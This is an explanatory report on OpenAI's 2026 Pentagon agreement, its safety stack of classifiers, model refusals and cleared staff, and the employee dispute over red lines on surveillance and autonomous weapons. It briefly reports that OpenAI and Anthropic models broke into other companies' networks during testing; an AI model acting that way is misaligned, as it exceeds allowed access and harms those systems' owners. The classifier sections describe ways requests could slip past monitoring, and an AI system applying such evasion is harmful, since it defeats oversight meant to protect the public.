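OpenAI's leaders told staff that technical controls would protect the red lines even where the contract's wording might not. Katrina Mulligan wrote on LinkedIn that these controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses". She described the Pentagon's position as "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", so long as OpenAI didn't try to govern military operations through usage policies. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes the post at length. If Mulligan is right, OpenAI could accept "all lawful purposes" and still refuse some lawful requests.

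### How a request would pass through the system

OpenAI lists its controls without explaining in detail how they fit together. In the order in which a request would probably meet them, they work like this:

1. An official on a classified network sends a request. The model runs in a data centre and not on the official's own device, so the request has to go through software that OpenAI runs.
2. Classifiers screen the request. These are smaller models that label text, for example as an attempt to track someone, and they can block it.
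3. If the request gets through, the main model may still refuse, because OpenAI has trained it to turn down certain tasks.
4. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help officials use the system, while cleared safety researchers look for failures. The company can then update the classifiers or the model.

The main advantage of a refusal over a contract clause is that it stops a misuse before it happens, whereas OpenAI could only terminate the contract afterwards. But OpenAI wrote that this design would also let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. That is a bigger claim, because the company would need to know why officials make a request and what they do with the answer.

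### The promise about refusals

On 3 March Altman repeated to staff his promise that the government would not force a model to perform a task it refused. Tom's Guide reports that he said OpenAI's role beyond its safety stack was mostly advisory.

A source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies told Field that OpenAI's classifiers aren't allowed to block an action if the government decides it is legal. The two accounts seem incompatible, because a rule that let the model refuse a request but stopped a classifier from blocking it would achieve little. OpenAI could train the model to refuse whatever the classifier would have caught. The "System Oversight" section may resolve the conflict, but the government has blacked it out.

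Even if Altman's account is correct, the Pentagon could respect every refusal and still ask OpenAI for a model that refuses less often. It also has alternatives besides Grok. By 1 May it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, and Emil Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). With several other suppliers available, the Pentagon gives up much less by accepting one model's refusals.

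### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon did ask OpenAI for a model that would refuse less, as the disputed paperwork that The Intercept published in September 2026 shows.

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from a document labelled "P00003", the expanded version of the 2025 prototype contract. OpenAI and the government signed a version of it three weeks before the classified agreement, so the phrase is not evidence of what OpenAI accepted on 27 February.

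It isn't clear that OpenAI accepted it on 6 February either. The Intercept had good reason to think so, because it had asked the Pentagon for final contracts, explicitly excluding drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. But OpenAI and the Pentagon both say this copy was a draft. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract. This explanation is vague, and the signed text would settle the matter.

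OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, also said the company "has never agreed" to language requiring minimal refusal rates. That denial would cover the 27 February contract as well, but outsiders can't check it while the text about Mission Models stays blacked out.

The phrase may have had a fairly innocent purpose. A model trained for the public might refuse to discuss explosives with a bomb disposal team, and a military customer would reasonably want that fixed. OpenAI could reduce such refusals without giving up its red lines. But a general target for fewer refusals would also push OpenAI to reduce those that protect the red lines, unless the contract exempted them.

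Mulligan wrote in a March post that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave". But according to OpenAI's reply, the Pentagon had proposed contract language about that, and OpenAI rejected it. She may have meant only the talks in late February, but the Pentagon was still less accepting of refusals than her post suggests.

### What a classifier can detect

A classifier could probably flag an obviously forbidden request, such as an official asking for the names and home addresses of everyone who attended a protest in Chicago. Requests with a harmful purpose are harder to recognise when their wording is harmless.

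Field's source gave the example of summarising an American's social media posts. Such a request might be part of a single background check or one of many thousands in a surveillance programme, and a classifier that processes each request separately can't distinguish between the two. OpenAI could require officials to state their purpose. This would create a record and might deter some misuse, but the classifier couldn't check whether the stated purpose was true.

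OpenAI could also look for patterns across many requests, as Boaz Barak assumes in his argument about the scale of mass surveillance. To do this, it would have to keep records of classified requests, link them across users and have cleared staff review them. The company hasn't said whether it can do any of this. An agency could still avoid a suspicious volume of requests by using ordinary software to combine and sort its data on people, then sending the model only the data on the few hundred it found most interesting.

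Dario Amodei's objection that a model can't determine whether its data comes from Americans is too strong for some kinds of data. A classifier could easily detect the Oklahoma coordinates in a year of phone locations from Tulsa. Intercepted messages are much harder to classify, since an American writing from abroad may look like anyone else. Someone could also remove place names and coordinates from a dataset before uploading it.

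OpenAI could make its classifiers stricter, but military analysts have lawful reasons to study large amounts of location data, such as tracking a foreign army's movements. A classifier that blocked every request resembling surveillance would block much of that work too. The Pentagon would then complain about refusals, and its proposed wording suggests it already had them in mind.

Weapons raise a similar problem. Field's source said that a classifier could not confirm whether a person had reviewed the model's decision to attack a target before the strike. Any review takes place after the model has given its answer and outside the system OpenAI runs. The software could ask an officer to confirm that a human will decide, but again it could not verify the officer's answer.

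### Whether cloud-only deployment keeps the models out of weapons

OpenAI's confidence that its models won't power fully autonomous weapons depends heavily on keeping those models in data centres. OpenAI argues in its post that the contract would not permit this use, "as this would require edge deployment". Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon making its own decisions in battle needs a model on board, because an enemy could cut its connection to a data centre.

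This argument holds for the last few seconds of an attack, when a drone that loses its signal can't wait for an answer from the cloud. But a weapon system also has to find targets, rank them and assign drones to them, and a model in a data centre could do all of that.

Anthropic had rejected a similar arrangement in its own talks. A source told The Atlantic that someone had proposed resolving the dispute over weapons by keeping Anthropic's models in the cloud, where they could combine intelligence before an operation but would not make the decision to kill. OpenAI accepted a very similar arrangement hours later, according to Hvylya's summary of the report. Anthropic thought the distinction between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". Networks can link drones on the battlefield to data centres, and the military will want the best possible connection because the most powerful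 models run there.

Transformer adds that drones like those used in Ukraine often already divide the work this way. A small vision model on a cheap onboard computer makes split-second judgments, such as whether an object is a target, and everything else happens in the cloud.

Suppose a cloud model analyses surveillance footage, chooses 20 vehicles and assigns a drone to each. Software on the drones then handles the flight and the strike. If no person checks the list, the model and drones together have selected and attacked targets autonomously, even though OpenAI's model ran only in a data centre. In ordinary English the model has also "directed" the drones, which OpenAI's red line forbids. Cloud-only deployment would not prevent this. A classifier might, if it identified the request as targeting, but it would lack information about whether an officer was going to review the list.

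Language models already help with targeting. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". A model can therefore be involved in an attack without being installed in a weapon, although the report doesn't show that this one chose targets without human review.

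Human review may not be enough either. Michael Horowitz oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, in which he discussed the risks, summarises the greater danger as generals "over-trusting their dashboards". An officer who approves whatever the model recommends would satisfy a requirement for human approval, and none of OpenAI's controls seems designed to detect that.

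The cloud restriction also applies only to the models OpenAI supplies under the agreement. The drone-swarm trial that Bloomberg reported in February used OpenAI's open-source models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. OpenAI can't screen requests to those copies or switch them off.

The restriction makes hardly any difference for surveillance. Field's source pointed out that mass surveillance involves so much data that an agency would almost certainly do it in the cloud anyway.

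Cloud-only deployment is still useful because it lets OpenAI update its safeguards and, in principle, stop the service. OpenAI could not easily do either with a copy of the model on a drone. But these abilities help it enforce a limit on weapons only if its other controls detect the forbidden use.

### What cleared staff can see and report

OpenAI's employees could supply some of the context a classifier lacks. One of its engineers working at a military headquarters might learn that a harmless-looking series of requests was part of a programme to watch Americans.

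Gizmodo reports that OpenAI executives said these engineers would help monitor how the Pentagon used the technology, but the released contract describes their job as helping government employees set up and use the system. The same person could do both, but an engineer who works daily to make the system useful to a military command is in an awkward position to police how the command uses it. OpenAI also promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but it says only that they will help improve the systems over time, not that they will approve each request.

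How much these employees see depends on the Pentagon. Even with a clearance, they can learn about a particular operation only if officials decide they need to know. According to The Intercept, the 2025 contracts allow the AI companies to receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats" to help them develop and release technology. Such a briefing may explain what analysts need from a model without revealing whom they are investigating.

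An engineer who saw a misuse could report it to a cleared manager or the Pentagon's inspector general, but could not tell colleagues who lack clearance, because sharing classified information with them is a crime. Most of the employees who signed the open letter would probably never hear of it. Sarah Shoker has pointed out that leaders might not know about a lawful but troubling use, so even an honest assurance from Altman would be weak evidence that nothing had happened.

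Anthropic's experience supports her. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know. If Zvi is right, Anthropic already had classifiers and engineers working with the military, but these evidently did not give its chief executive a clear view of how the military used the model in a major operation.

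It is even harder for outsiders to check whether the controls enforce the limits. Poulson notes that "other transaction" agreements, the type under which OpenAI won its 2025 contract, are exempt from disclosure in the government's public spending database.

### Evidence from the classified deployment

Connie LaRossa's remarks a few days after OpenAI signed the agreement showed that the company had not finished the safeguards when it signed. Engadget, citing The New York Times, reported that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses. Employees who trusted the safety stack in March were therefore relying on safeguards that were still planned.

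The Pentagon's 1 May announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists OpenAI among the eight companies cleared for networks that handle secret and more highly classified data. It describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions no company's red lines. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising details, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available.

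The military's own ChatGPT is for controlled unclassified information, meaning sensitive material that is not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*). Its launch on 31 August is therefore not evidence about the classified deployment.

By September, The Intercept was reporting that AI tools from the prototype programme were deployed across the Pentagon's classified networks. It did not report how often OpenAI's model had refused requests there, whether a classifier had blocked a lawful use, or whether officials had asked for looser settings. Evans said at the time that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines, but he gave no figures or examples.

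OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. The incidents led Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, to question whether such firms were fit to help build guardrails for the military. They show that OpenAI had failed to contain its models in an environment it controlled, and on a classified network it would depend on the Pentagon for much of what it could see. But the models in those tests were acting on their own, so the incidents don't show that a classifier would miss an official's request.

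## Who should decide how the military uses AI

Even if OpenAI could build a perfect classifier, someone would have to choose what it blocks. Almost no one in the dispute wanted an AI company to approve or reject individual military operations. The harder question was whether a company may refuse a whole category of lawful use. Altman argued that elected governments should decide how the military uses AI, but he also promised limits that would hold even if the law changed.

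### The all-hands meeting of 3 March

At a meeting on Tuesday 3 March, Altman had his first chance to take employees' questions since OpenAI signed the agreement. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told them, according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise about how to apply the technology, but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

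As an example, Altman said an employee might think that "the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad", but "you don't get to weigh in on that". The US had attacked Iran three days earlier and had previously captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid. Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that CNBC took the words from a transcript. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn't 'get to make operational decisions'* carries an ABC News story with the same words from ABC's own source, so the quotation is well supported.

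Altman told staff that Hegseth would make operational decisions. This probably did not reassure employees who objected to how Hegseth had treated Anthropic the previous Friday. Gold reports that Altman still hoped the government would tolerate OpenAI's safety stack because its models were good.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman called the deal "complex, but right", with "extremely difficult brand consequences", as quoted in *OpenAI looking at contract with NATO, source says* (Sultan and Kalia, 2026). He also found the episode "painful" and seemed to regret that OpenAI had looked "not united with the field", according to Gizmodo's *Altman Reportedly Tells Staff OpenAI Wants Another Classified Contract*.

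That headline refers to Altman's remark that OpenAI was considering a contract to put its technology on all of NATO's classified networks. As he described it, OpenAI was already considering a second classified deal four days after the first. A company spokeswoman later told the Journal that he had misspoken and that the opportunity was for NATO's unclassified networks. That work would be closer to the paperwork on GenAI.mil than to the intelligence and targeting work that worried staff.

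The Bloomberg, CNN and ABC accounts quote Altman's answers but none of the employees' questions. An employee may have asked for a say over operations in Iran or Venezuela, or Altman may have chosen those examples himself.

### The argument from democratic authority

Altman had already given his reasons on X. Kahn reports that he was "terrified of a world" in which AI companies "act like they have more power than the government", and was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives over officials who answer to Congress and the voters. Two days after the all-hands meeting, he told an investor conference that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says 'Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.' Which Government?*. He conceded there that the democratic process has "some deep flaws", but thought it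 "better than all other systems", according to the Journal's account in AlterNet's *'Opportunistic and sloppy'*.

His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Advanced AI will have a large effect on military and political power.
2. Whoever sets the rules for the military's use of AI therefore holds a lot of public power.
3. In a democracy, that power should belong to people whom voters can remove, either directly or through the officials they elect. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company.
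4. A supplier that forbids a lawful use puts its own judgment above the government's.
5. A supplier should therefore offer advice and build a safe product, but leave lawful decisions to the government.

This is a strong argument against letting a company judge individual operations. Even people who oppose a war might not want a chief executive to be able to switch off the military's AI because he opposes it too. The argument also applies to employees, since nobody elected them either.

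The Trump administration made a similar argument against Anthropic, but much more aggressively. In a statement reproduced in Techyes' *Pentagon designates anthropic supply chain risk ai standoff*, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

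The fourth step is the weakest, because a refusal overrides the government only if the government can't find another supplier. In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, which partly involved using AI to analyse aerial surveillance images for the military. Their protest contributed to Google's decision not to renew its contract, but the project continued because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, as Nolan recounts.

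Anthropic had more power than that in February 2026, when it supplied the only large language model on the military's classified networks, but much less by May, when the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. Altman's argument is therefore stronger when fewer companies can build leading models. In August, he was still warning on a podcast that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

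This is also a problem for the employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided". They wanted Google and OpenAI to hold out together with Anthropic, and a joint refusal by the leading companies is much closer to the private power that Altman feared than a refusal by one company. In the signers' defence, they asked the companies to refuse only two uses, and the Pentagon said it had no interest in either.

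Altman's plan for protecting the safety stack has the same difficulty. If the government tolerates OpenAI's safeguards because it badly wants OpenAI's models, the company is getting its way through market power. The government could also reject those safeguards more easily if a competitor caught up.

Altman did not fully accept the fifth step either. According to Bond and Brumfiel, he told CNBC on the morning of 27 February that companies should work with the military as long as it complied with legal protections and "the few red lines" that OpenAI shared with Anthropic. He later said that he would be equally "terrified" of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Semafor reports that he promised to refuse such work even if it became legal because "it violates the Constitution".

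Appealing to the Constitution let Altman refuse the government of the day while still deferring to a higher democratic authority. But the courts decide what the Constitution allows. If they upheld a mass surveillance programme and OpenAI still refused to take part, the company would be acting on its own judgment, as Anthropic did. Altman therefore agreed with his critics that a company may sometimes refuse a lawful use. They differed more over whether OpenAI's contract had secured that right.

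### The case for limits beyond the law

The most common reply to the democratic argument is Anthropic's point that the law lags behind the technology. Irpan, who signed the employees' court brief, explains why this matters in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War* (2026). The effort of collating everything the government holds on a citizen currently limits domestic surveillance, and AI could remove most of that effort without any change in the law. Irpan would accept a less efficient government if this protected civil liberties.

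If he is right, a practice can be lawful even though neither voters nor their representatives have approved it. Congress could tolerate agencies buying location records while analysts could study only a few people at a time, without ever considering what would happen once a model could study everyone. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, noted that members of both parties in Congress had opposed the purchases.

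Congress could have banned the practice but hasn't. Some members oppose it, but a company that acts on what it thinks Congress would want is guessing. Still, a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than mistaken surveillance, because the government can find another supplier or Congress can expressly authorise the use. If a government uses surveillance against its political opponents, as Boaz Barak feared it might, it damages the elections that are supposed to hold it accountable.

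Altman's principle is also unclear about which elected officials a company should obey. Hegseth is an appointed official, and the Pentagon can act in ways that Congress has never debated. OpenAI also has customers in many countries. If the governments of NATO's 32 members disagreed about a use of AI, a company that deferred to elected governments would still have to choose which one to follow.

A simpler reply is that suppliers can decline a contract. Amodei accepted that choosing contractors was the Pentagon's "prerogative" and offered to help it move to another provider. Irpan also accepted that the government may drop a contract, and that it might not want usage limits that could make it lose operational control. He agreed with Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that the Pentagon should have cancelled Anthropic's contract and declared such limits unacceptable. But he objected to the supply-chain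 risk designation, which he called "an exceptionally retributive action".

On this view, neither the company nor the government has to accept the other's judgment, because either can refuse a deal. But a company is not free to refuse if the government punishes it for doing so. Altman opposed both the designation and the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so he agreed with most of his critics on this point.

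The two main red lines also need different justifications. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability, which is the kind of technical advice Altman said the Pentagon would hear from OpenAI. Irpan went further and did not want such weapons to exist, although he could imagine an exception for shooting down a missile already in the air.

A company can't object to mass surveillance on the same technical grounds, because the worry is that the models would be too good at it. Refusing that work is a political and moral judgment, so the democratic argument applies more strongly.

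### Refusing a category and vetoing an operation

A category limit, such as "No mass surveillance of Americans", rules out a type of use in advance for all operations. An operational veto would let a supplier block a particular operation it disapproved of, for instance by refusing to help plan a strike on Iran. Altman's example at the all-hands meeting was about an operational veto.

Anthropic's chief executive drew this distinction himself in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published two days after that meeting. He wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and that his two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". The Pentagon did not accept the distinction. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell answered Anthropic's request for those exceptions by saying that no company would dictate "how we make operational decisions" (Breaking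 Defense, *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*).

The Pentagon had a reason for its suspicion. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that no company could object to individual use cases. He also brought up a claim that Anthropic had raised concerns with its partner Palantir. Anthropic had reportedly asked how the military used its technology in the Maduro raid. The company denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, but that doesn't rule out its having asked Palantir. NDTV reports that Altman suggested to his staff that a desire for control over operations may have contributed to Anthropic's trouble.

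A supplier needs some facts about military operations to know whether anyone has crossed a red line, and asking for them is not the same as vetoing an operation. But an official could reasonably wonder what the supplier would do with the information.

The distinction is also less clear in practice. Suppose a commander wants a model to match drones with targets during an attack, and the supplier believes no person is checking the matches. If the supplier refused, it would be applying a category limit, but it would still disrupt the attack. The supplier has little protection if only the Pentagon may interpret the limit, but a supplier with the right to interpret it can sometimes stop an operation.

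OpenAI's approach is more exposed to this problem than a contract clause is, because a model can refuse in the middle of an operation, while lawyers usually argue about a clause before or after one. Altman told staff that OpenAI would have no say over operations and that the government would not force a model to do something it refused to do. Those statements are consistent only if the model's refusals follow general rules rather than OpenAI's opinion of a particular operation.

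The main demands that staff made in public were for category limits or a better process:

| Demand | Who made it | What it would have limited |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing without human oversight | Signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" | Two categories of use |
| Contract limits that add something to "all lawful purposes" | Implied by Leo Gao's criticism | Categories of use |
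| More deliberation about surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI's haste, and by implication two categories of use |
| Review of the contract by independent lawyers | Jasmine Wang and other staff | No military use |

The letter's wording fits this reading. Its signers asked executives to keep refusing the Pentagon's "current demands for permission", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, and did not mention any operation. Kalinowski's lines come closest to case-by-case control, because a judge or a military officer would have to approve each instance of surveillance or lethal force, but OpenAI would have no part in those approvals.

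None of the employees who criticised the agreement under their own names is known to have asked for a veto over military operations. Altman's Iran and Venezuela example was a good answer to such a demand, and it may have described the Pentagon's terms fairly, but Gao and Kalinowski could not learn from it whether OpenAI could refuse a lawful kind of surveillance.

### The employees' court brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, OpenAI and Google employees filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer arguments to a court. It had 37 signatories, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Those from OpenAI included Gao, security engineer Grant Birkinbine and forward deployed engineer Zach Parent.

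The signatories all signed in a personal capacity, so the brief does not represent the position of OpenAI or Google. Microsoft filed a brief as a company. Irpan wrote that he had considered the possible effect on his career but did not expect it to be large.

The signatories argued that Anthropic's red lines addressed legitimate concerns, that the government had used its power improperly and arbitrarily, and that punishing Anthropic would harm the American AI industry. Their main claim about company limits was that, in "the absence of public law," the contractual and technological requirements that developers impose are "a vital safeguard" against catastrophic misuse (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*).

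The opening condition limits the signatories' argument to cases where the law is silent. Defending developers' limits in those cases is easier to reconcile with democratic authority than claiming a general right to overrule the government. Congress could take over setting the limits by passing a law. It is less clear what the signatories would want a developer to do if Congress expressly permitted mass surveillance, and they may not all agree. Irpan's opposition to autonomous weapons, for example, does not seem to depend on whether they are legal.

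They also named both contracts and technology, whereas OpenAI's leaders had argued that technical controls were often more reliable than contract clauses. This fits Gao's earlier criticism, since a contract that only repeats the law can't be a safeguard where no law exists.

Like Altman, the signatories opposed the designation, but they went further, arguing that the public benefits when developers set their own limits. OpenAI and Google employees also made their case to an appeals court, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'*.

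## How leadership responded and what changed

OpenAI's leaders amended the surveillance wording within three days and adopted company-wide rules on national security work in July. As far as the public record shows, they did not strengthen the contract's limits on weapons or let independent lawyers read it. It is hard to tell how much employees influenced the changes, because customers, lawyers and the press were complaining at the same time.

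### What staff heard before the deal

In his memo of 26 February, Altman told staff that OpenAI opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and wanted people to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. According to Axios, he called the dispute "an issue for the whole industry". Employees who had signed the open letter that day could take his position as agreement with them.

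Other parts of the memo were closer to the Pentagon's position. Altman wrote that the dispute "isn't about how AI will be used, but about control", and that a private company can't be more powerful than an elected government, as quoted by the television station KQ2. He also indicated that OpenAI would exclude uses that were "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments". Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit surveillance and autonomous weapons outright, while Altman's version relied on the law to exclude the first and on cloud deployment to exclude the second. OpenAI signed roughly those terms a day later. The memo was therefore a fair guide to what he was seeking, but an employee who noticed only the shared red lines would have expected stronger limits.

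Reports differ on when OpenAI's own talks began. The New York Times reported that Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, on 25 February. But Axios's sources said talks about classified use had "accelerated" during Anthropic's dispute, which implies that some had started earlier. Both accounts could be right if Altman's approach turned slow discussions into a real negotiation.

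The negotiation was probably further along than Altman's memo suggested. He wrote that OpenAI was "going to see if there is a deal", and that leaders would meet the safety teams on Friday "before we decide what to do". He also promised an all-hands meeting and office hours. At the all-hands on Friday afternoon he described a potential agreement, Goldman reports, and he announced it a few hours later. Staff knew a deal was coming but had about a day to influence it.

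### Explanations and an admission

Altman, Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak tried to calm employees by explaining the deal in more detail, according to The Information. Barak was a sensible choice because he works on AI safety and had his own doubts about military work. No transcript of these conversations is public, so it isn't clear whether staff learned anything about the contract that outsiders didn't.

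On Monday 2 March, Altman admitted a mistake in an internal post, which he later shared on X. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). He said the issues demanded clear communication and that he had been trying to avoid "a much worse outcome", but that the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". He called the episode a good learning experience for "higher-stakes decisions in the future".

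Altman apologised for the deal's timing and appearance. He did not write that the terms were bad, and he presented the new wording as a way to make OpenAI's principles "very clear", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026). This understates the change, because the amendment explicitly covered purchased data for the first time. If the first version had already ruled out using such data, OpenAI would have had much less reason to go back to the Pentagon.

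After Caitlin Kalinowski resigned five days later, OpenAI issued a statement but has announced no further changes to the contract. The news site The American Bazaar quoted a spokesperson as saying that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI", with red lines of "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The company recognised that people had "strong views" and promised to keep talking to employees and others. It did not answer Kalinowski's main complaint that it had deliberated too little before committing itself. It also described the weapons limit more broadly than the published contract, whose weapons clause applies only where law or policy already requires human control.

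### What critics asked for and what they got

The table covers demands from current and former staff. The call to publish more of the contract came mainly from former employees and outsiders, while current staff put more weight on an independent review.

| Demand | What OpenAI did | Did critics get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance limits that go beyond existing law | Added a ban on deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data | Largely, if the wording holds |
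| Stronger contract limits on autonomous weapons | Announced no change to the clause | No |
| Publication of the full contract | Published eight sentences | No |
| Review by independent lawyers | Announced none | No, as far as is known |
| More deliberation | Admitted rushing, and set up a review process in July | Only for later decisions |
| Opposition to Anthropic's designation | Opposed it publicly and asked for the same terms for every lab | Yes, but OpenAI kept its own deal |

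On the last row, Altman had a good answer for employees who wanted OpenAI to speak up for Anthropic, but not for those who wanted OpenAI to hold out alongside it. He was still pressing the Pentagon to offer Anthropic the same terms on 2 March, Axios reports. A Pentagon official replied that Anthropic had refused reasonable discussion because of "personal vendettas". Anthropic got its first relief from a court, which blocked the government's measures in late March, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

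### How far employees caused the amendment

Axios's sources said Altman approached Michael to rework the contract, and they described "widespread backlash" over the risk of mass surveillance. The sources did not say whose complaints mattered most.

Customers had reacted before most of the named employees spoke. City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT jumped by nearly 300% on Saturday 28 February from the day before, compared with a typical 9%. That figure doesn't measure how many people left for good. Anthropic's Claude also overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store that weekend. Scripps News wrote that the customer reaction "seemingly prompted" Altman's statement.

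Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that some legal experts were also questioning whether the law restricted large-scale analysis of Americans' data, the gap that the amendment tried to close. Anthropic had raised the same issue in its own talks, so Altman did not need to learn of it from his staff.

Some evidence suggests that employees mattered too. Altman addressed his admission to them first, and three of the deal's main defenders spent time reassuring them. OpenAI had also deliberated for months over whether staff would accept its earlier decision to put ChatGPT on the Pentagon's unclassified platform. The company has good reason to care what its researchers think, because it depends on them and its competitors would gladly hire them.

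But the amendment does not look like a response to employees in particular. It addressed commercial data, which lawyers and the press were also complaining about. The request for a review by outside lawyers was more specific to staff and their supporters, and OpenAI did not visibly act on it, even though a confidential review would have been little trouble for the Pentagon. The amendment also left out limits on weapons, which the open letter had asked for along with limits on surveillance. That omission is weaker evidence that OpenAI was not responding to employees, because the Pentagon might have refused to change the weapons clause.

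The Pentagon also had to agree, and it had reason to, because its officials had been telling the public that they had no plans to spy on Americans. One official told Axios that the new language showed the argument "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

Employees probably added to the pressure on OpenAI to amend the contract, but the company might well have done so without them. They may have had more influence on Altman's memo of 26 February. Dozens of them signed the open letter that day, and in the evening Altman wrote that OpenAI shared its red lines. But he also wrote that OpenAI had "long believed" in those limits, and no published account connects the memo to the letter.

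### The comparison with Project Maven

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the usual example of employees changing a company's military work. Nolan writes that staff objections contributed to the decision not to renew the contract. The link between protest and result is clearer at Google than at OpenAI, because it did what the protesters wanted and gave up business to do so.

Google's employees had an easier decision to influence because their company could let a contract run out, while OpenAI had just signed one and would have had to renegotiate or terminate it. The OpenAI critics also mostly had a different goal. Many accepted military work and wanted a contract with better limits on it rather than a withdrawal.

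Maven also shows that a withdrawal may achieve little outside the company. The project continued without Google, and military leaders have credited it with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. By February 2026, Google was itself negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work. Google's withdrawal could count as a success for a few years if the main goal was to avoid taking part. But if the goal was to restrain the military's use of AI, a binding clause in OpenAI's contract could have achieved more than a refusal, at least for the work the Pentagon gave OpenAI.

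### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July, OpenAI published a set of National Security Principles, its largest change to how it decides on military work. The principles cover its existing Pentagon work and future partnerships with security agencies and law enforcement. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes listening sessions across the company and consultation with staff from research, safety, policy and government partnerships. The company also brought in David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, to help run the process and give his independent judgment.

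This was much closer to the deliberation Kalinowski had wanted, though it came more than four months after OpenAI signed. Kris has the sort of background employees might have wanted in a lawyer reviewing the contract, but OpenAI says his role is to help with the principles. There is no public record of him or any other independent lawyer analysing the full agreement for staff.

Under the principles, OpenAI will use a set process to judge national security opportunities. Its decisions will become precedents, like "case law", and it will share them with employees where legal and security obligations allow. That could help staff notice if the company's limits gradually changed. It would help less with classified work, because those obligations would probably keep the most important details from most employees.

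The limit on weapons is looser than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which barred anyone from using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The principles instead reject the use of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, had already used the phrase "appropriate human judgment" at a conference in April and attributed it to the Pentagon (Nextgov, *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*, 2026). The phrase is very close to the standard in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons.

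OpenAI says this standard "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". Suppose an officer orders a group of drones to destroy any armoured vehicle in a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours, and an OpenAI model picks the vehicles and assigns the drones. In ordinary English, the model is directing autonomous weapons, so the February red line would forbid it. The principles might allow it, because a person chose the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI would give such a system "heightened scrutiny" but does not rule out targeting.

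OpenAI says its February restrictions are consistent with the principles. That is true only if "direct" has a narrow meaning, as Sarah Shoker had suspected when she first read the word. The company also wrote that it did not think "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" was the right line to draw. In 2024, its executives had defended the Anduril partnership to employees as purely defensive work.

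The principles address the danger that people will approve whatever a model recommends. OpenAI wrote that human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and that it would consider whether reviewers have the capacity to assess a system's output. A company that applied this standard strictly would reject some systems that meet a simple requirement for human approval.

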